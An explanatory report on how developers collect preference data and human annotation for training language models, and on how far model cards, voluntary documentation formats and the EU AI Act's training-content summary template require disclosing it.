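# Disclosure of training data and human annotation under AI transparency rules

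## What is preference data, and what could be disclosed about it?

Training-data disclosure means telling people outside an AI company what went into its models. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, images and other media that developers collect in bulk, much of it from the web. They also learn from a far smaller set of judgments about how a model should answer, many of them made by paid workers. Laws in the European Union, California and China now require developers to disclose some information about training data. An academic project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on their openness, and many developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, training, tests and limits. Knowing how developers gather and use the judgments makes it easier to see how far the laws, the index and model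 cards cover them.

### How developers train a model, and where people come in

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025; current version September 2026), gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pre-trained Llama model from Meta supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with senators, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

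This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

The amount of human data can be small. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning. About 40 mostly English-speaking people did the labelling, according to Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. Yet OpenAI's labellers preferred the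 answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 problems with checkable answers. Several newer developers train a set of specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them all. A human judgment may therefore affect the final model only indirectly, by shaping one of the specialists.

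Workers and users both contribute to this process. Workers write example answers, although Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced theirs. They also compare answers, rate them for safety, and try to provoke bad ones. Some of their work is building tasks for reinforcement learning, each made up of a prompt and a grader that scores attempts. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in and around this trade for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, heard that a task typically sells for $200 to $2,000. Firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell these tasks and their software environments too. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, its developer, Anthropic, stores the whole conversation and may train on it.

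### A preference record and the reward model

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person or an AI model judged better. Here is an invented one.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My landlord won't fix the heating. Can I stop paying rent until he does? |
| Answer A | Yes. He has broken the agreement, so you owe him nothing until the heating works. |
| Answer B | Be careful. In many places a landlord can evict you for withholding rent, even when repairs are overdue. Report the fault in writing and ask a tenants' advice service what your local law allows. |
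| Choice | B is better |
| Annotator | 0417 |
| Guideline applied | Prefer the answer that warns the user of a serious risk, even if it is less direct. |

Real records often contain more information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The choice is always relative. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, and one still counts as the chosen answer.

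Training needs only some of these fields. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models, defines a preference record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a less-preferred answer. Training does not use the annotator's number or the guideline, so an outsider who obtained the exact training data would still not know who chose the preferred answer or what guideline they followed.

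Some methods train the main model directly on such pairs. The older route goes through a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a judge prefers B:

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer B a score of 2 and answer A a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A single published score would therefore be meaningless without another score to compare it with.

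Developers train the reward model by adjusting it so that the recorded choices become more probable. The usual penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty for annotator 0417's choice of B is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen A, the penalty would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the two scores more, in the opposite direction. After many thousands of records, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Annotator 0417's judgment therefore affects replies to questions that the annotator never saw.

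### AI feedback and checkable rewards

The judge can also be an AI model. Anthropic popularised AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model receives the prompt, the two answers and a principle from a written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Early versions compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A and B, while current ones more often write out their reasoning first. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long constitution, which Claude uses to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

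Much of the appeal of AI judgments is their low price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but biased, for instance towards a model's own answers. Some researchers have had good results from sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what mix of human and AI judgments they use.

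Developers do not need preference data when a program can check the answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. Türkoğlu reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. No program can check advice to a tenant this way, so for such prompts developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. An AI judge scores the answer against these criteria. A rubric for the landlord question might include "warns that withholding rent can lead to eviction". Developers can also create preference pairs without a judge. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g, then asks again without that condition. The developer records the first poem as preferred over the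 second for the stricter request.

All this blurs the line between human and synthetic data. The landlord record would look the same if a model's name replaced "0417". But people would still have written the principle that the model applied, and earlier human choices may well have trained the model to judge. An automatically graded coding problem can likewise depend on an engineer who wrote both the problem and its tests. A developer who calls such data synthetic is right about the source of the last judgment, but a disclosure rule that only requires data to be labelled human or synthetic will miss much of the human labour.

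### A ladder of disclosure

There are many options between disclosing nothing and releasing everything. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing and applies each to the landlord record, with invented details.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider learns about the record |
|---|---|
| That it used human feedback | At some point in training, people compared answers. |
| Who supplied the feedback | Annotator 0417 worked through a named contractor. |
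| The annotation guidelines | The full instructions, including the rule about serious risks. |
| Annotators' number, location and pay | 0417 was one of 900 people in two named countries, at a stated hourly rate. |
| Aggregate statistics | Two annotators agreed on 74% of pairs like this one. |
| The records | The prompt, both answers and the choice, perhaps with 0417's number. |
| The reward model | The scores of A and B, and of any other answer the outsider cares to try. |

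Anthropic's public notice on model training is an example of the lowest level of disclosure. It explains that the model generates several responses to a prompt and that human reviewers evaluate them by criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The notice does not name a supplier, include the reviewers' guidelines, or give the number of reviewers or their pay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 discloses slightly more. It states that the workers come through "data work platforms", which Anthropic does not name, and that they do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Because Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution in full, the public can read more about the standard for Claude's own rankings than about the standard for the human rankings.

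NVIDIA's dataset is a good test of how useful the more detailed levels of disclosure are, because Wang and colleagues reached most of them. They name two suppliers, Scale AI for general, scientific and coding prompts and Translated for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms train their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Without the suppliers' names, an outsider could see the pattern in the records but would have no reason to suspect a difference in training.

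The guidelines are even more informative. Annotators had to flag and skip any request for legal, medical or financial advice, so the landlord prompt would never have entered this dataset. Someone reading the 40,476 records could find this out only by noticing that such requests were missing.

Wang and colleagues report more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions and include a table of shares by country. Annotators in the United States made up 57% of the total for general prompts but 25% for code, where India had 20% and Egypt 15%. Wang and colleagues give no pay amounts. They state only that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and that Scale AI's rates depend on skill, project and region.

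Agreement figures can be misleading. The dataset scores 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team calculated this score after keeping only the three closest judgments on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely, and they acknowledge that this filtering helped raise the score. Because the score describes only the remaining data, a developer who published it without the filtering rule would make the annotators seem to agree more than they did.

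A developer can release every record and still skip a lower rung, as the missing pay figures show. A developer who uses direct preference optimization has no reward model to disclose on the top rung, because this method trains the main model on pairs without a separate scorer. For tasks with checkable answers, the nearest equivalent to a reward model is the grader. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

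### Public, regulators and vetted researchers

How much a disclosure harms a developer, and what it is useful for, also depend on who receives it. A published disclosure is available to everyone, including customers, journalists, competitors and the annotators themselves, and the developer cannot take it back. The EU's public summary of training content is an example.

A regulator can receive the same material in confidence. It could read the contract with 0417's employer, ask why the guideline on serious risks changed between two versions, and compare the answers with the developer's public statements. It would need legal powers and staff with time to read the material.

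Vetted researchers are outsiders whom a developer or an authority has approved to work under agreed conditions. They might run a thousand tenancy questions through the reward model on the developer's computers, then publish their findings without taking away any records. This access could be more informative than a public table of averages for questions such as whether the reward model favours cautious answers over useful ones.

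A developer may therefore disclose very little about its preference data to the public and considerably more to a regulator. Anthropic already deals with the public, regulators and external evaluators on other matters. It publishes a system card, maintains a compliance framework for California's and the EU's rules, and has external evaluators test versions of a model. In the system card, Anthropic describes the framework and the external testing in connection with severe risks from the finished model, and does not mention regulators or evaluators examining annotation.

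## What do model cards say about training data and annotators?

Years before the EU adopted its template for training data in 2025, researchers were asking developers to document annotation. They proposed datasheets, data statements and model cards in 2018, and a longer set of questions called CrowdWorkSheets in 2022. All four are voluntary. The model card became the usual format for documenting a model, but "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that introduced it, leaves the details about annotators to other documents.

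### Four formats and their questions about annotators

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote a list of questions for the creators of a dataset and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. Several concern the people behind the data:

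- Who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors), and how much did they earn?
- Did anyone carry out an ethical review, and what was the outcome?
- Did anyone clean or label the data, and did the creators keep the raw version?
- Did the people to whom the data relate know about the collection and consent to it, and can they withdraw their consent?

In a preference dataset, the consent questions would apply to users whose conversations went to annotators, and arguably to the annotators too. The question about the people who collected the data covers their pay but not their age, nationality or language.

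*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks for this kind of personal background. A data statement should give the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of both the annotators and the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. Bender and Friedman reason that people's social position affects how they perceive the language they are labelling. For the landlord record, the background of whoever wrote the rule about serious risks would matter as well as that of annotator 0417. Bender and Friedman also saw a conflict with privacy, especially in small groups, and suggested publishing ranges and asking annotators for permission. The current version of the format, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), still has a section on annotator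 demographics.

Model cards describe a finished model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They mainly wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, such as older women or people with darker skin. They were much less strict about training data, which they warned "may not be possible to provide in practice". A developer with proprietary data could give basic details about the groups represented in it and any likely biases.

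Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the documentation published with a dataset should cover who annotated it, their instructions and pay, and how often they agreed. This works well for a public dataset with its own datasheet. But a private dataset has no release for a datasheet to accompany, and the model card's rules already allow the developer to omit the details. One of the paper's two example cards, for a classifier that detects toxic comments, has this problem. Its training-data section consists of the word "proprietary", the kinds of forum the comments came from, a mention of crowdsourced labels and the definition of "toxic". It does not say who applied the definition or what they earned.

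*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains the most thorough questions and argues against treating annotators as interchangeable. In one study it cites, people with ties to Chicago communities and graduate students of social work gave significantly different labels to the same Twitter images when looking for signs of gang violence. Expertise does not always help. In another study, medical experts were more likely than non-experts to mark a text as stating a medical relation that it did not state, because they already knew the relation was true.

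Díaz and colleagues also connect working conditions to data quality. They cite a median wage of roughly $2 an hour on crowdwork platforms and a survey in which 94% of workers reported rejected or unpaid work, often because of unclear instructions. Their 25 questions follow the stages of building a dataset.

| Stage | What the dataset's developers should explain |
|---|---|
| Writing the task | Which parts are subjective; what they assumed about annotators; how they chose and tested the wording; what risks annotators faced and whether they had a warning; the exact instructions |
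| Selecting annotators | Which perspectives they favoured; which they screened out; whether they selected people by demographic traits; any aggregate demographic statistics; whether such traits may have affected the answers; whether the pool includes communities that a model may affect |
| Choosing a platform | Which platform they used; why; whether it supplied the annotators they wanted; how annotators could communicate with them; what annotators earned, and by what standard |
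| Analysing the results | How they defined and checked quality; what patterns of disagreement they found; whether they looked for the causes; how individual answers became final labels |
| Releasing the dataset | Whether the annotations may go out of date; which changes in definitions would make them less useful; whether the developers will limit use; whether annotators know about the release and will hear of changes; whether annotators can withdraw their data |

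A developer could answer nearly all of these questions without releasing any records. The question about how individual answers became final labels is especially useful for preference data, as NVIDIA's filtered agreement score showed.

### What OpenAI and Meta once published

OpenAI's researchers answered many of these questions in their early papers on human feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a demographic survey of 21 annotators, who were more likely to be white and American. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that searches the web to answer questions, names the suppliers of its annotators, links to their instructions and reports that they were paid by the hour. Ten contractors from the freelance site Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI provided the rest. The five most active contractors produced around half of the data, so readers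 given only the total of 56 would have assumed a much wider range of opinion than the data contained.

The InstructGPT paper went further. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired their 40 or so annotators through Upwork and Scale AI and described how they chose them. Candidates had to do well on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a rough cut-off at 75%;
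- agreement with the researchers on how to rank answers, with the same cut-off;
- the quality of their own answers to sensitive prompts, with a rough cut-off of 6 out of 7;
- their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI used the last criterion as a substitute for demographic selection, which it could not legally use in hiring. The two agreement criteria favoured people who already made the same judgments as OpenAI's researchers.

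Annotators chosen with a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not explain the level of agreement. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, even though two annotators would have disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

The demographic figures come from a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, so 22% is about four people. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' documentation, misreads one of the survey's figures, saying that 53% of annotators were based in Southeast Asia. In fact, 53% of respondents identified as ethnically Southeast Asian. On pay, 17 of the 19 agreed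 that they had been fairly paid, which indicates satisfaction but doesn't give outsiders a wage to compare with a legal minimum. The paper's acknowledgements thank the annotators by name.

Ouyang and colleagues explain in the text of their paper that OpenAI changed its instructions to annotators. When annotators labelled the training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests of the model, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The long excerpt printed in the paper comes from the instructions for the final tests, so someone who read only the excerpt would get the priorities behind the training data backwards.

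InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much and gave several possible answers to a simple question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told annotators in the guidelines to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the reward model learned to do the same.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether it mattered which people did the judging. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the excluded group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. Replacing some annotators with others from the same pool would therefore have changed little, but the experiment could not show how people from a different pool would have judged. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators did not represent everyone the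 model would affect, and that the instructions they gave the annotators and the choice of customers' prompts also shaped the result.

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes the collection of preference data in particular detail. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches. The model's answers changed as it improved, and a reward model trained only on older answers would have become less accurate.

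Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times the number in the two Anthropic datasets it also used. Comparing this total with OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would be misleading, because OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the prompts could have produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI removed ties. Counts of preference data are comparable only if developers state what they are counting.

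Meta also reported that, on the safety data, its safety reward model predicted the annotators' choice 94.3% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better. When the difference was negligible, it did so only 55.3% of the time, little better than guessing. A large set of comparisons could therefore contain much less information than one would expect from its size if many of the pairs were close.

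Meta left out of its safety data every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer. Nobody can tell from the remaining data how often annotators preferred the unsafe one. Meta also told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness above helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a harmful answer. OpenAI had told its annotators almost the reverse. Outsiders can compare these priorities only because both companies published them.

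*Llama 2* reports that work from different annotation suppliers led to markedly different model performance, which is a good reason to want suppliers' names disclosed. Meta used 27,540 example answers. It found that the model's own answers were often as good as those written by people, so it suggested having annotators spend more of their time comparing answers.

OpenAI later gave less detail about its annotators. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about them for GPT-4 or OpenAI's subsequent work.

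### What ordinary model cards contain

Most model cards come from people and organisations who upload models to Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the site as it stood in October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used an automated keyword search to find which sections of the cards had been filled in.

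| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many model cards have a completed training section, but only about a quarter of all cards describe the training data there. Of the completed sections, 32.7% described the data and 39.5% gave technical settings such as the batch size. The people who labelled the data are not among the main themes that Liang and colleagues found in these sections.

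Model card authors seem to fill in the information they already have. Training software can record its settings automatically, whereas Hugging Face users said that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. About 85% of the environmental sections appear to have been taken directly from the output of automatic model-building tools. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think about their answers. But for a fact such as energy use, automation is clearly better than an empty section, and an annotation platform could perhaps report hours worked and hourly pay in the same way.

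A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes each writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But an outsider can only write about what is already public, so the employee could not have reported what a developer's annotators earned unless the developer had published it.

Newer cards contain more about testing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 sampled Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. The sample is small and the method differs from that of Liang and colleagues, so the two studies do not reliably measure change over time.

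### What leading developers disclose now

Anthropic's cards are far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card's contents list shows both "Training data and process" and "Crowd workers" starting on page 12. The card for Claude Opus 5 covers both subjects in less than a page.

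Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It does not say how much came from each kind of source. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to data work platforms without naming them, which puts it just above the lowest level of disclosure about annotators.

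OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* uses wording that is even harder to classify. It lists the text data as public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and "human-generated text". That last phrase could cover a web page, a contractor's example answer or both, and it doesn't show whether anyone compared the model's answers.

Meta gave more detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper describes a process similar to Llama 2's, in which annotators compared answers from two different models. For some prompts, annotators also edited an answer to improve it, which gave Meta three ranked versions: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta included aggregate statistics on its preference data. Meta also explained that it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at each stage, but used only the latest batches to train the main model directly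 on pairs.

NVIDIA disclosed more with HelpSteer3-Preference, except about annotator pay, but that was a dataset release, the kind of publication for which Gebru and colleagues designed the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets." A developer who publishes only a model and its card has no similar occasion to answer them.

### Why cards are long on safety tests

Company policy and law both give developers reasons to report safety tests. Anthropic states that its card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests related to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's own commitments on severe risks, and to its framework for complying with California and EU rules. The card also covers cybersecurity, alignment and the model's possible welfare. Anthropic needs many of these results for its own release decisions, so including them in the card takes relatively little extra work.

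Competition is probably another reason developers disclose more about test results than about preference data. Rivals can often check how a model behaves by using it, but a description of the preference data would tell them something about how to build one. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to withhold proprietary data when they proposed model cards. Their format also has sections for evaluation data, metrics and results, but none for annotators.

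Readers need to know something about a model's training to interpret its test results. If a developer trains a model on thousands of comparisons that reward it for refusing a certain kind of request, then tests it on very similar requests, a good score would show that the model had learned those cases but would be weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI addressed this point in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card on 3 September, it revised the section on alignment to clarify which tests it had constructed after training and how one of them related to the training.

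## What does the EU's public summary of training content require?

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose AI models must tell the public what they trained each model on, in a "sufficiently detailed summary". A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, and its provider is the body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Unlike a model card, which is voluntary and can leave out whatever the developer prefers not to discuss, the summary must follow a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The template covers preference data, but a provider can describe all its human annotation in a sentence or two.

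### The legal duty and its purposes

The duty takes up a single sentence of the Act. Most of the guidance on how much to disclose comes from Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider could, for example, list the main data collections used to train the model, such as large databases, and describe other sources in a narrative. Lawmakers wanted the summary to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, and they wanted a simple template that took account of trade secrets.

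A summary is "comprehensive" if it covers many kinds of data, and "detailed" if it tells the reader a lot about each. For example, a complete list of websites with nothing about annotation would be detailed but not comprehensive. The recital favours breadth, which probably explains why the template includes annotation at all and why it requires so little information about it.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists several groups who should benefit:

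- Copyright holders can find out what kinds of content a provider used and where it came from.
- Consumers and people whose personal data a provider collected can see in one place whether it scraped the web or used their interactions with its products.
- Companies that build products on the model can judge how diverse its data are and take steps against discrimination or the neglect of some languages and cultures.
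- Researchers can assess the model's limits and the possible harms of its data.
- Users and businesses can see whether a provider trained on their data, or on the output of another company's model, which may make markets more competitive.

Facts about annotators would serve some of these aims. A company in Lisbon offering the model to Portuguese tenants would learn something from the annotators' countries and languages, and a researcher would learn more from the annotators' guidelines. But the Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law meaningfully. The rights the Commission discusses include intellectual property, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science. It does not discuss the labour rights of the people who label the data.

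### Who must publish, and by when

Any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish the summary. A provider based outside the EU must also give the name of its authorised representative in the EU.

Developers of open models, which anyone may download and modify, must also publish the summary. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they are exempt from two other duties, which are preparing technical documentation for the authorities and providing information to companies that build on the model. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risks, the Act's category for the most advanced ones.

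A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. Its summary then needs to name the original model and cover only the data used for the modification. A provider with several versions of its own model can publish one summary for all of them if the contents would be identical. If not, the summary for a later version can cover only the additional training data, with a link to the original summary.

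Providers must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they keep training the model, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change its content in a materially significant way. Preference data would rarely trigger an early update. For example, Meta collected preference comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, and another batch of the same kind would not have changed a general description of the data.

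The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. If they can't find some of the information about an older model, or could find it only with disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gap in the summary.

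The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the breach must be intentional or negligent, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

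The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the summary requirement. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's pages for Articles 53 and 101 reproduce the law as it stood on 27 July 2026 and label the Omnibus's changes. Neither the duty to publish a summary nor the size of the fines is labelled as changed.

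The European Commission had also left open the possibility of revising the template before enforcement began, but it does not seem to have done so. Its page for the template gives 24 July 2025 as the only date and lists no later version.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. The recipients included developers that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

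The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can ask for corrections. It does not check whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. An annotator could presumably use these to report that a provider had left human labels out of its summary, but would have little to report if the summary mentioned them accurately, even in one sentence.

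### How the Commission drafted the template

The AI Office held a public consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. It then showed its preliminary approach to people helping to draft the Code of Practice, a voluntary code providers can use to show they comply with other duties in the Act. It also discussed the draft template with a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states are represented, and with a working group of the European Parliament. The final template takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders. In its questions and answers on the template, the European Commission lists them as model providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society and public authorities. It does not list trade unions or annotators separately, although some may have taken part as civil society.

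Providers have to use the finished template. The Commission describes it as a "common minimal baseline", and most sections end with an optional box where providers can disclose more.

### The template, field by field

The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself, the model versions the summary covers, any earlier model they are based on, and the date they reached the EU market. The provider then lists the modalities, or kinds of media, in the training data, and for each one ticks a size band and describes the types of content, such as scientific text, source code or social media comments.

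| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

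The top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom, so a provider that used 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 9 trillion. The sizes also combine all sources, so readers can't tell from them how much text came from websites, books or annotators.

Providers must also give the latest date on which they acquired data and describe the languages covered, with particular attention to the EU's official languages. They should mention other features of the data, such as regional or demographic ones, where the information is relevant and readily available. A provider could choose to report the annotators' countries here, but the field is about the content of the data, so a provider that left the annotators out would have a good defence.

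The second part of the template is a list of data sources under six headings.

**Public datasets (Section 2.1).** These are datasets compiled by a third party that anyone can download free of charge. Providers must name and link to each large one and, if they used only part of it, explain in general terms how they chose that part. A general description is enough for smaller ones.

**Private datasets from third parties (Section 2.2).** If a provider has licensed data from rightsholders or their representatives, it needs to disclose only that fact and the data's modality. The Commission's reason is that those rightsholders signed the agreements and already know about them. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the provider must name the main ones if they are publicly known. If they aren't, it describes their modality, the nature of their content and their languages.

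**Crawled and scraped data (Section 2.3).** Providers must disclose much more about data they collected from the web themselves. They must name their crawlers (the programs that visit websites and copy their content) and explain what the crawlers were for and how they behaved at paywalls and similar barriers. They must also give the collection dates, describe the kinds of site scraped, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. A company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a small company with the same data would list 1,000.

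**User data (Section 2.4).** The provider answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained on users' interactions with its AI model, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as an email service or a social network. If it answers yes, it describes the products in general terms and gives the modality of the data. It does not have to report data that a customer supplied to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

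Section 2.5 covers **synthetic data**, meaning output from other AI models, including AI feedback, that is used directly to train a model. Providers must name any general-purpose AI models on the market that they used this way and link to those models' summaries where possible. They must also give information about other models they used, including their own unreleased ones. They can leave out AI tools that only cleaned or enriched data, for example by writing descriptions of images.

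**Section 2.6** covers all other sources of data. The Commission's examples are data from offline sources, media that the provider digitised itself, datasets "labelled by humans commissioned by the provider", and human-generated data from reinforcement learning. A provider states whether it used any such data and, if so, writes a narrative description of it.

The third part of the template covers data processing. EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content). Providers must describe how they respected these opt-outs and, in general terms, how they kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data. They may add further information about processing.

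### Where annotation falls

The notice states that the summary should cover all stages of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, which is the main use of preference data. A provider therefore cannot leave out annotation just because it came after the main training run. Where in the summary the provider reports annotation, and in how much detail, depends on who made the judgments and how the provider obtained them.

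| Data | Section | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, ratings or example answers from people whom the provider commissioned | 2.6 | That it used other sources, and a narrative description |
| AI feedback | 2.5 | The modality, and the name of the model that gave the feedback or information about it |
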